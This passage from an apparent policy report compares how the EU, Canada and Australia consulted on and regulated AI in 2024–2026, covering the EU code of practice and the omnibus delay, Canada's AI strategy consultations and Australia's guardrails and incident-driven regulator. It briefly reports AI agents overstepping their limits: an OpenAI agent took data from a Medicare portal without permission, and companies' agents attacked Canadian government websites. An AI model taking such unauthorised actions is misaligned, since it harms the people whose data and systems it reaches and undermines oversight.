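The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, but the public knows its contents only from news reports. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, wrote that the Americans wanted the code withdrawn. A prominent AI scientist took a milder view in MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, advising the drafters to treat the letter as suggestions for improvement.

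Days after the letter became public, the Commission postponed the final code, which had been due on 2 May. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* mentions the letter alongside heavy lobbying by technology companies and criticism from many other sides. The delay therefore cannot be attributed to Washington alone, and neither can the weaker security standard in the final text. American businesses had been complaining since before President Trump took office. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the first draft "deeply flawed" and said it put a disproportionate burden on American companies.

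Some evidence points away from American influence. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reports that copyright was one of the administration's concerns, yet Freshfields found that the final copyright chapter was firmer than the third draft's, replacing promises of "best efforts" with plain commitments. The EU also refused the requested pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

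Trade talks gave Washington more leverage than a letter. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without naming the AI Act. In late November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in Brussels that the EU should change its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. His demand cannot have prompted the digital omnibus, which the Commission had already proposed, but American officials had been making similar complaints all year.

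The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a more orderly procedure. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to notify other members of draft product rules that depart from international standards and could significantly affect trade. Members can then comment while the text can still change. The EU notified members of its draft AI Act in 2021. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper from the World Trade Institute, discusses the legal difficulties of applying the agreement to AI, which companies build into services as well as goods.

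In a related case, China commented on an EU proposal to simplify product rules in seven existing laws, and the European Union (2026) published a written reply. Such replies let outsiders see which foreign objections a government accepts, but the European Commission tells exporters that the agreement sets no binding deadline for them. Members can also raise concerns in WTO committees. Lachmann (2025) found that a growing share of the concerns about digital trade did not fit the idea that dialogue defuses tension. China, the EU and the United States were the most prominent participants, and AI was one of the contentious subjects.

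| Route | What is documented | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| American letter, April 2025 | Its receipt, and its contents as reported by the press | That it delayed or weakened the code |
| Trade talks, 2025 | A joint promise on digital barriers, and a public demand to change digital rules | That the EU delayed parts of the Act in return for lower tariffs |
| WTO procedure | Notifications, and many comments and replies | That a comment changed the final text |

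### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025. It had already used the consultation accompanying the AI Continent plan to ask companies what they found difficult about the Act, and had run a separate four-week call for evidence on simplifying digital rules in September and October. Its questions in both focused on burdens and uncertainty. People who thought the Act too weak could reply, but the Commission did not ask them where the Act needed strengthening.

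The main proposal was to delay the rules for high-risk AI until the supporting standards were ready, with a final date after which they would apply regardless. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states, preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

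| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test schemes, or "sandboxes" | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse | None | December 2026 |

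Besides moving dates, the omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, leaving the Commission to add AI safety requirements under the existing machinery law, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote. It also allowed the Commission to limit the Act's application where rules for products such as toys or medical devices already contain similar requirements.

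### Repair or retreat

The argument that the omnibus is a repair depends on the missing standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, and the standards are supposed to explain how to test this. Without them, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept. Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body, knew how far the work had got and gives this as a reason for the delay in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The explanation also predates the delay. According to Torchio and Goodger, it emerged amid rumours of a pause in May 2025 that the Commission had considered one only in case the standards ran into trouble.

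But late standards do not explain the machinery exemption, which has no end date. The Commission was also inconsistent. In July 2025, when companies pressed it to delay enforcement, it said this would not happen "at this time", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, it proposed a delay. The Commission presented the omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten the burden on business, so companies' complaints were plainly one reason for it.

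American pressure is harder to establish as a cause. EU leaders began asking for simpler rules in October 2024, before Trump had won the election, because two reports by former Italian prime ministers had warned that Europe was falling behind economically. The omnibus also did not change the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to America's leading AI companies and were the subject of the American letter. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would have had good reason to change those rules first. Although the omnibus was meant to simplify regulation, it also added the new ban on sexual images, which followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok and affects that American company.

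The delay was therefore probably a fix that became longer and broader because of Europe's own campaign for competitiveness. American pressure may have contributed, but the omnibus can be explained without it. The first row of the timetable is unchanged, which matters more to governments concerned about frontier AI than the headlines about delay. Europe's protections will arrive 16 months late for governments concerned about AI in hiring or policing.

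Because the Act was law, the Commission needed eight months and two public votes to change the dates, and foreign companies could follow each step. But they could not rely on the original date, and those that had spent money early to be ready for August 2026 gained little by doing so.

### The Act as a model abroad

Supporters of the AI Act hoped that other countries would copy it, as many had copied the EU's data protection law. The code of practice may spread more easily than the Act, because companies can apply the same safety procedures everywhere. CSET suggested that the code's safety chapter could shape what governments around the world expect of frontier developers. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, advised the EU to work with middle powers to build an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches.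 It also noted that middle powers tend to prefer non-binding rules, which limits how much of the Act they are likely to adopt.

South Korea came closest to following Europe. Its parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the European law entered into force, with special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's high-risk rules. The penalties are far lower, with fines capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, although the Commission had proposed delaying the EU's rules two months earlier. Korea said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, but its science ministry had made this plan public before the Commission proposed the delay.

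Korea is unlikely to have copied the omnibus, given the order of events, though its officials would have known about the debate in Brussels that preceded it. They also faced similar pressures at home and from abroad. Korean companies complained about unclear duties, and in a November 2025 trade document Korea promised the United States that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

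Brazil's Senate approved a bill with European-style risk categories in December 2024. Before the vote, senators took social media recommendation algorithms off the list of high-risk systems, which was the bill's most visible concession to industry. The lower house was still considering the bill when the Commission proposed the omnibus eleven months later, so Brazilian legislators could learn from Europe's difficulty before setting their own deadlines. The EU had set its deadline before it had any of the technical standards that the Act's risk categories require, and a country that borrows those categories needs standards too.

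## Canada's 2025 consultation and its "AI for All" strategy

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to say what should go into a new national AI strategy. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Seven weeks later his government opened another consultation, on AI transparency. Canada had already failed to pass one AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, so foreign companies had reason to wonder whether it would try again. The government published the replies as well as its own summary of them, which gave those companies an unusually complete record in which to look for an answer.

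### Thirty days in October

More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, a record for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department that ran the consultation. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department's summary, reports over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six per respondent. About 83% replied as individuals. Of the 3,132 respondents who gave a location for their organisation, around 2% were outside Canada. They number only about 60, but they are firmer evidence of foreign participation than anything in the American comment file.

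Officials grouped the questions under eight headings. Seven questions were about commercialising AI and helping Canadian companies grow, including one on what would make them "own the podium". Three were about safe AI and public trust, and three about security. One trust question was about which standards and regulations Canada needed, so new rules were open for discussion. No question mentioned losing control of advanced models, though respondents could raise it when answering a question about emerging security risks.

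The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 people, who wrote 32 reports under the same headings. All three members assigned to commercialisation were company executives. The four assigned to safety and trust were a dean of engineering, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, a law and business student, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models.

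Human rights groups criticised the process in an open letter. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reports that they objected to the short deadline, a perceived slant towards industry and the lack of diversity on the task force. The letter's organisers then held their own public consultation. A spokesperson for Solomon's office told BetaKit that the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with under-represented groups and regions.

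The complaint about time is the easiest to assess. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reported that Solomon had wanted to present the strategy by the end of 2025 but postponed it because officials needed time to absorb the replies. The strategy came out seven months after the consultation closed, so giving charities and community groups another month to respond need not have delayed it much. The complaint about industry has some support in the choice of questions and task force members, but less in the list of respondents, 19% of whom described themselves as business representatives.

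### Four language models and a summary

The department used AI to sort the replies. It first used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, to analyse their keywords, topics and sentiment. Staff then ran the answers through language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which cleaned up the text and assigned each answer to themes and sub-themes. People checked the work at several stages and aimed for the system to categorise at least 90% of answers correctly. The department took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output.

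It called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". A 90% success rate would still allow more than 6,000 misplaced answers, but random mistakes on that scale would hardly change the main themes. A bigger problem is that officials wrote in the summary that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting talent and that concerns about premature use of AI were "widespread", without saying how many people held either view. They also did not publish the instructions they gave the models or explain how they measured success.

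BetaKit therefore did its own count, searching the replies for words from lists of related terms. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%, although the department had featured productivity prominently in its summary. A keyword count is a crude measure. For example, BetaKit treated "ethical" as a sign of concern about harm, but a company promoting its ethical AI would use the same word, and one of the government's own questions used it too. The count is still good evidence that the public was less enthusiastic than the list of questions might suggest.

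BetaKit could check the summary because the department had released the raw data and the task force reports. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa welcomed that release and the department's openness about its use of AI. In the American case, outside researchers sorted the responses and the government offered no summary of its own. A foreign official with little time will probably read the Canadian summary rather than the 64,600 answers, and will therefore depend on choices that the department has only partly explained.

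BetaKit also noticed that the main findings resembled what Solomon and Carney had been saying before the consultation, for example about sovereign AI and moving from pilot projects to real use. This resemblance makes the summary weak evidence that the public persuaded the government to adopt these policies. It does not prove that officials or their software skewed the summary, because officials had asked how to build sovereign infrastructure, and respondents would naturally write about building it.

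### What the government promised

Baker McKenzie's guide *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) dates the summary to 2 February. The Government of Canada published the strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), four months later. The 50-page document is organised around trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Its central argument is that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it.

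The government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. It expects AI to add nearly C$200 billion to the economy, or about 3% of GDP, and to help create 250,000 jobs by 2031, though the jobs target is "up to" 250,000 in one passage and "over" 250,000 in another. The government separately promises up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people, including 45,000 from existing student placement and summer job schemes.

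The summary and the strategy together show which public concerns the government acted on.

| What respondents wanted | What the government offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing under Canadian control | A public supercomputer, and C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing | Commitment |
| AI education for everyone | Free basic training, and AI lessons for 1 million students | Commitment |
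| Stronger privacy rights | A new privacy law | Commitment |
| Certification of safe AI | A "Trusted AI" certification programme, without a budget or date | Commitment |
| Protection from biased systems | A promise to update laws and standards, with no specific measure | A sentence |
| Limits on data centres' use of energy and water | An assurance about clean power and "robust environmental standards" | A few sentences |
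| Consent and payment for creators whose work trains AI | C$50 million to help creators use AI, but no change to copyright | Nothing |
| Independent audits and strict liability laws | No duty to undergo audits and no liability law | Nothing |

Most of the commitments involve spending public money or making AI easier to adopt, while most of the requests that received no commitment would have imposed duties or costs on AI developers. The privacy law is the main exception. Respondents had also urged caution, and many were strongly sceptical of generative AI. The government acknowledged this scepticism, citing a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and reporting that half of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity. But it treated low trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption, and planned to increase business use of AI fivefold despite the calls for caution.

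The strategy's firmest safety promise was C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, do research and evaluate models. That is about 2% of the C$2.3 billion in spending that BetaKit counted in the strategy, and the same amount as the programme for creators. Spread over five years, it would add about US$7 million a year to the institute's existing budget. This is more than symbolic for a country with few frontier developers, but far less than Britain gives its AI Security Institute.

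The government promised to "proactively work with" frontier AI companies on cyber and national security threats, but did not require them to test their models or report accidents. It also offered to support research on models "built with safety at their core", without specifying an amount. It gave the example of LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to develop systems that could oversee AI agents.

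The strategy gave more detail on sovereignty. The government estimated that Canadian businesses would need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The sovereign data centres it was negotiating with private partners would supply 0.85 gigawatts of that, or about 15%, and large foreign cloud companies would supply much of the rest. Officials wanted infrastructure that a foreign government could not restrict or withdraw. Their concern looked justified when the United States temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models that same month.

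### What reviewers found missing

Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) quoted opposition Conservatives and independent experts who found the strategy "very short on details". Rieger (2026), in *Is Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*, wrote that the government's spending made its aims clear, but noted that ministers had neither introduced nor outlined the promised privacy law. She quoted Taylor Owen, one of the task force's four members on safety and trust, who thought that including the protections in the strategy would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were "not adjacent to Canada’s AI ambitions, but a core part of them".

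The government soon addressed some of the gaps Rieger had found. By the end of June it had introduced Bill C-36, on privacy, and Bill C-34, which covers online platforms and AI chatbots and would require labels on AI-generated content. A bill is a much stronger signal than a paragraph in a strategy, but it may take a long time to have any effect. In a submission to the government, the law professor Michael Geist said he expects Bill C-36 to do little for transparency about automated decisions until at least 2030 (Geist 2026, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*).

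In comments to the same consultation, the Canadian digital rights group OpenMedia (2026) objected that the commission proposed to enforce the privacy bill would sit within a ministry whose main interest was promoting investment in AI. Foreign regulators hoping to work with the commission have reason to watch whether Parliament changes this.

### Two reports of the same launch

A foreign reader's picture of the strategy can depend heavily on one article. For example, China's state news agency, Xinhua, based *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) on the prime minister's news release. The article reported the C$200 billion, the 250,000 jobs and the adoption target, followed by training, help for small businesses, the supercomputer and Canada's three AI research institutes. It did not mention safety or privacy.

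The release contained plenty on both. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) begins its list of measures with trust, including action on deepfakes, protection for chatbot users and more capacity for the AI Safety Institute. Xinhua used material from before and after this passage, so it did not simply cut the release from the bottom.

In Global Government Forum, a publication for civil servants, Aldane (2026) mentioned the drive to spread AI through the economy but emphasized "tech sovereignty and public trust" in his summary (*Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*). A third account, written for privacy professionals, combined sovereignty and adoption with the protection of personal data (White, *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption*). All three were accurate, but a reader would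 think Canada had published an industrial policy if they saw only Xinhua's account, and might expect a government preoccupied with safeguards if they saw only Aldane's headline.

The example cannot show what the Chinese government thought of the strategy. Xinhua's article is a short wire story, and its writer may have picked the figures because they were easy to report. Chinese diplomats in Ottawa could read the full document, and Chinese officials have a record of studying foreign AI policy closely. Three articles are also too few to establish that Chinese and Western media generally cover AI plans differently. There is also no sign that a government or company acted differently because of what one of these outlets left out.

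### The transparency consultation

In the June strategy the government had promised to "work on AI transparency", and mentioned watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI-generated content. The consultation that opened on 23 July was much more specific. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) listed five areas in which "further action may be warranted":

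- detecting and identifying content that AI has generated
- helping people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- providing clear, consistent information about how developers built a system and what it can and cannot do
- tracking serious incidents that involve AI
- tracking what AI agents do and how they interact

Incident tracking matters most for safety because it could reveal failures that companies would rather keep private. Canada had a recent reason to want it, because after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the public learned that OpenAI had earlier flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Solomon met the company to press for more transparency and stronger safety measures.

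AI agents carry out tasks, such as buying goods or changing computer code, with little supervision. When one causes damage, investigators need to know which agent acted and who was running it. By the autumn, agents from American companies had attacked government websites in Canada and two other countries, which made identifying agents and their operators more urgent than it had seemed in July.

The Government of Canada (2026) invited "Canadians and residents of Canada" to respond, so it did not formally ask foreign governments for their views. Respondents had two months, twice as long as in 2025. They could fill in an anonymous survey or email comments, and the department again said it might use AI to process them.

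Accounts differed on how far the government had committed itself. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) said officials wanted advice on "how to regulate" deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents. Hemmadi (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Ottawa wants the public's input on AI transparency rules* that the department was "considering measures". His wording is closer to that of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, which describes areas where the government "could potentially take action". The law firm Miller Thomson told clients that the outcome could be anything from legislation to voluntary codes, technical standards or literacy programmes.

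Respondents had different priorities. Geist proposed an AI Transparency Act that would make companies publish their safety policies, including when they escalate a dangerous conversation, and disclose which works they used for training. The act would also require yearly reports on government demands for users' data. OpenMedia warned against relying on disclosure to solve every problem, and wanted people to be able to refuse an AI system's involvement and appeal to a human. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* favoured rules proportionate to risk over labelling every use of AI.

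### A council without civil society seats

On 2 October, nine days after the consultation closed, Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy should develop, including on safety. Its members include researchers, investors, executives, public officials and AI safety specialists. A campaign called AI by All responded with an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaigners had sorted the members by background and found nobody clearly designated to represent civil society or community organisations, and no dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, labour or disabled people.

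Human rights groups had made much the same complaint about the task force a year earlier. The campaigners called the October 2025 consultation a "sprint" and asked for a permanent role instead of further invitations to comment "after major decisions have already been shaped". The government can reply that it chose members for their expertise and that anyone could answer its consultations. But a council member can advise ministers repeatedly, while a survey respondent contributes once, and that answer may be reported only as part of a theme. Foreign readers judging which Canadian concerns will last therefore need to consider the council's membership as well as the number of replies.

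### Towards rules, or putting them off

There are good reasons to see the second consultation as progress. Officials moved from general questions about building trust to questions about specific problems, and gave incidents and agents far more prominence than the strategy had. The government also already had a bill before Parliament with a labelling requirement, which covered part of the subject. An incident reporting system needs detailed decisions about which incidents count as serious and who must report them, and a government that skipped this work would probably write a poor rule.

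It can be called a postponement because the government already knew that Canadians wanted transparency. In its February summary, the department had reported a general consensus that trust depended on transparency and accountability, and that respondents wanted independent audits and clear disclosure of AI use. Yet in July it was still asking whether to act, and had put forward no draft that a company or foreign regulator could compare with a final text.

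By early December 2026 the department had not published its promised "What We Heard" report. That means little so far, because the department took three months to summarise the 2025 replies, and at a similar pace the new report would come out around Christmas.

On the available evidence, the government has moved towards rules on labelling and put off a decision on incidents and agents. Foreign developers can start preparing for labels by working from the text of Bill C-34. They have much less reason to spend money on a Canadian incident reporting system, particularly since Australia's government consulted in far more detail on mandatory AI rules and then withdrew them.

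## Australia's proposed guardrails and its National AI Plan

In September 2024, Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and asked the public what kind of law should enforce them. In December 2025, it released a National AI Plan that did not include them. Eleven months later, the prime minister announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. A foreign developer that relied on each announcement would have had to revise its forecast of Australian law twice in a year.

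### Ten guardrails and three kinds of law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) argued for new law in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, writing that the country's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the risks of AI. Earlier consultations had persuaded officials that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. Australia had rules on the development of gene technology and nuclear technology, but few on how companies develop AI.

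The guardrails would have applied to developers and to "deployers", the organisations that put an AI system to use. They covered testing, transparency and accountability, and were meant to prevent harm before anyone encountered the system. For example, companies would have had to test their models, keep humans involved in decisions, and let people challenge decisions AI had made about them, according to *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024).

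The department divided high-risk AI into two groups. The first was systems with known or foreseeable uses, and the department proposed principles for judging the risk of each use. Optimising parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather would count as low risk, so the guardrails would not apply. The second group, general-purpose models, needed its own definition because these models have too many possible uses to judge one by one. The University of Sydney objected that this could make every system built on such a model high-risk by default, including its own chatbots.

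Officials offered three ways to make the guardrails law:

- Adapt existing laws one field at a time, so that a medical regulator, for example, would add the guardrails to its own rules.
- Pass a framework law that sets out the guardrails once, and amend existing laws to fit it.
- Pass an AI Act for the whole economy.

Officials said the guardrails would bring Australia "closer into line" with the European Union and with what Canada and Britain were proposing. As models, they cited the EU's AI Act; Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was still before Parliament; and the AI bill that Britain's new government had said it would introduce. They argued that similar rules would save Australian exporters money, attract foreign investment and avoid a "race to the bottom".

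The government had not committed to any of this. It described the three laws as options it was considering, and it had no bill, regulator or start date. The only related funding in the paper was A$4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws. But the paper's subtitle included the phrase "introducing mandatory guardrails", and officials told businesses that adopting a new voluntary standard would prepare them for future rules. Some readers took the outcome as settled. AMTIL, a trade publication, headlined its article *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The article quoted the industry minister, Ed Husic, who said people wanted protections "if things go off the rails".

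### Three hundred submissions

The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). It drew over 300 submissions, most of which the government published. The department's *Published responses* page does not tally support and opposition, so readers would have to read the submissions to gauge the balance of opinion.

Supporters of the paper included the Law Council of Australia, whose *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called it "thoughtfully prepared". AI safety advocates, in their submission *Mandatory Guardrails*, welcomed the paper's recognition that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons.

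Industry groups were more guarded but did not reject regulation outright. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the AIIA, an association of technology companies, supported "clear, risk-based regulations" that left room for innovation. Ai Group, an employers' organisation, commended the government's approach in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) but warned against undue burdens, especially on small firms.

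At least one foreign organisation took part in the consultation. The Center for Data Innovation, the American think tank that later advised the White House on its action plan, submitted *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024).

### The advice to pause

The most influential opponent of the guardrails was the Productivity Commission, an independent government body that advises ministers on economic policy. In its August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the commission recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where officials could neither adapt existing law nor write a rule that applied to all technologies. It also advised the government to pause the guardrails until reviews had found the gaps in existing law. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the commission estimated that AI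 could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and raise labour productivity by 4.3%.

Those figures describe the gains from AI, so they are an argument against the guardrails only if binding rules would slow adoption. A year earlier, the industry department had argued that low public trust was already holding adoption back and that regulation would help.

The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* accepted that reviews of the law were useful but argued that waiting for them could expose people to significant harm. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia agreed with the commission that Australia did not need a comprehensive AI Act, but wanted work on the guardrails to continue "as a priority". This position was coherent because the government could have dropped the AI Act and still put the guardrails into existing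 laws, which was the department's first option.

### What the plan put in their place

The Australian government gave up both. On 2 December 2025, ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton released the National AI Plan and stated that established laws would remain the "foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" (quoted in MLex, *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms*, 2025). The plan has three goals, which the Australian Government (2026) later restated in its reply to a Senate inquiry: to capture the opportunity, partly by attracting global investment; to spread the benefits; and to keep Australians safe.

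| | Proposals paper, September 2024 | National AI Plan, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | "Not fit for purpose" | "Robust", and the basis for managing AI's risks |
| High-risk uses | Ten mandatory guardrails | No guardrails |
| General-purpose models | Possible duties for developers | Monitoring and testing by a new institute |
| Legal form | Three options, including an AI Act | No standalone law |
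| When to act | Before a system can cause harm | "As they arise", in the plan's phrase about challenges |
| New money for safety | A$4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws | A$29.9 million for the institute |

In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the change a "major reversal". The first row of the table supports them, because it shows that the government went from describing the law as unfit to describing it as robust, although Parliament had not overhauled it in those fifteen months.

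The main new safety measure was the AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced a week before the plan. The institute would monitor and test AI systems and share what it learned, according to IAPP. Charlton said it would "help identify future risks" so the government could respond, The QLDR's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reported. Australia would also join the international network of such institutes, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*.

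The institute's A$29.9 million, or about US$19.5 million, is a small fraction of the £240 million that Britain gave its own institute in 2025. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* called for A$100 million a year, to put the Australian institute alongside the British one. Still, the government kept its promise to set up the institute, which existed by July 2026. That made the institute a better guide to Australian policy than the guardrails had been.

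In a speech on AI safety, Charlton argued that governments must respond to frontier risks they cannot yet fully prove, because once the evidence is undeniable "the window for getting ahead of it may have closed". This is a good argument for an institute that looks for dangers early, but it also applies against the plan's intention to respond to challenges as they arise.

### Why the government changed its mind

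Worries about productivity are the best-documented explanation for dropping the guardrails. The Productivity Commission's advice came four months before the plan, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, was calling for a "sensible middle path" on AI. But the commission had proposed only pausing the guardrails until the legal reviews were complete, while the plan dropped them. Ministers also did not wait for the commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which is dated eight days after the plan.

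A change of minister also mattered. Ed Husic had launched the guardrails, but others held his job by the time of the plan. The news agency AAP reported that Labor had rejected a standalone law "pushed by" the former minister.

Industry lobbying is plausible but harder to show. In their 2024 submissions, the two business groups asked for flexible rules and light burdens, and the government gave them more than they requested. Companies may have asked for more in private meetings, but that is an inference.

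The influence of American policy is also inferred. The Trump administration had turned against AI regulation in January 2025, and a government hoping for American data centres had a reason not to be stricter than Washington. No minister cited this in the statement that accompanied the plan. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* drew the opposite conclusion from American policy, arguing that deregulation made American laboratories less likely to deal with risks at the source and that Australia therefore needed to act.

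The European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act probably came too late to be a main cause of Australia's decision to drop the guardrails. It came only weeks before the Australian plan, and the Productivity Commission had already given its advice in August. But the proposal did remove an argument for keeping the guardrails. Officials had justified them in 2024 by pointing to Europe, Canada and Britain. By December 2025 the Canadian bill had failed, the British one had not appeared, and Europe was trying to postpone its high-risk rules, so keeping the guardrails would no longer have meant joining a group of similar countries.

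Domestic causes are enough to explain the reversal, so foreign influence remains unproven. It may have made the decision easier.

### Terms for building in Australia

In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved back towards binding rules, starting with data centres. He set up an Office of AI in his department to draft national standards. He also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", as Information Age reported. He expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

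The consultation on the standards ran for three weeks, from 18 September to 9 October. The official notice, PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), lists energy, water, community engagement, local infrastructure, skills, and the size at which a data centre should fall under the rules, but not safety. The consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), covers safety under the heading "Australia's security and safety will benefit from AI training", which presents training mainly as a source of safety rather than a danger.

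According to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026), companies that train large models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security baselines and report certain incidents to the federal government. These proposals were firmer than the heading suggests, and a reader of the notice alone would have missed the return of mandatory safety rules.

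A foreign developer could also work out much of what it would pay. Data centres of 30 megawatts or more would have to:

- finance enough new renewable generation to match their demand, with batteries, hydropower or gas as backup
- pay for their own grid connections and contribute to water infrastructure
- cut their consumption when the grid is under strain

Companies training models would also have to invest in local skills and research. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised that no company should train on Australian creative works without the artist's control, but Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) noted that copyright reform remained unresolved.

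In return, the government offered faster approvals under one national framework. It also advertised Australia as a "trusted Five Eyes member" (the intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the government wanted frontier models trained in Australia and that its cyber chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI. Albanese said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality", because doing so might lose Australia the investment.

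The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, wanted Australia to ask for more in return for hosting American data centres. It proposed using the new standards to make the data centres conditional on a promise that Australia could use frontier models. The temporary American restrictions of June 2026 had shown why a country might want such a promise.

The proposal had a large gap. Its safety duties applied to companies that trained models in Australia, so a developer that trained abroad and sold to Australians would not have had to report anything under them.

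### After the Medicare breach

An incident on 18 June 2026 had already shown why that gap mattered. An agent from the American company OpenAI entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took information without permission. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and apologised for the breach and the delay.

On 10 November, Albanese announced legislated standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The government also accepted all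 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

These duties bring back the testing, transparency and accountability requirements proposed in 2024, but apply them to the developers of the most advanced models. The 2024 guardrails would have covered a bank or an employer that used AI in a high-risk setting. Without them, someone who wants to challenge an automated decision must still rely on existing law.

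Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU already had binding rules for the most capable models. He explained that the law needed to catch up with "a very fast-changing world", as quoted in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The breach explains the timing better than any foreign plan does. It also makes a second retreat more politically damaging, because Albanese made the promise himself after an incident that voters could easily understand. Foreign developers therefore have more reason to prepare than they had in 2024, but Albanese did not say how large the fines would be when he announced the regulator.

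## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

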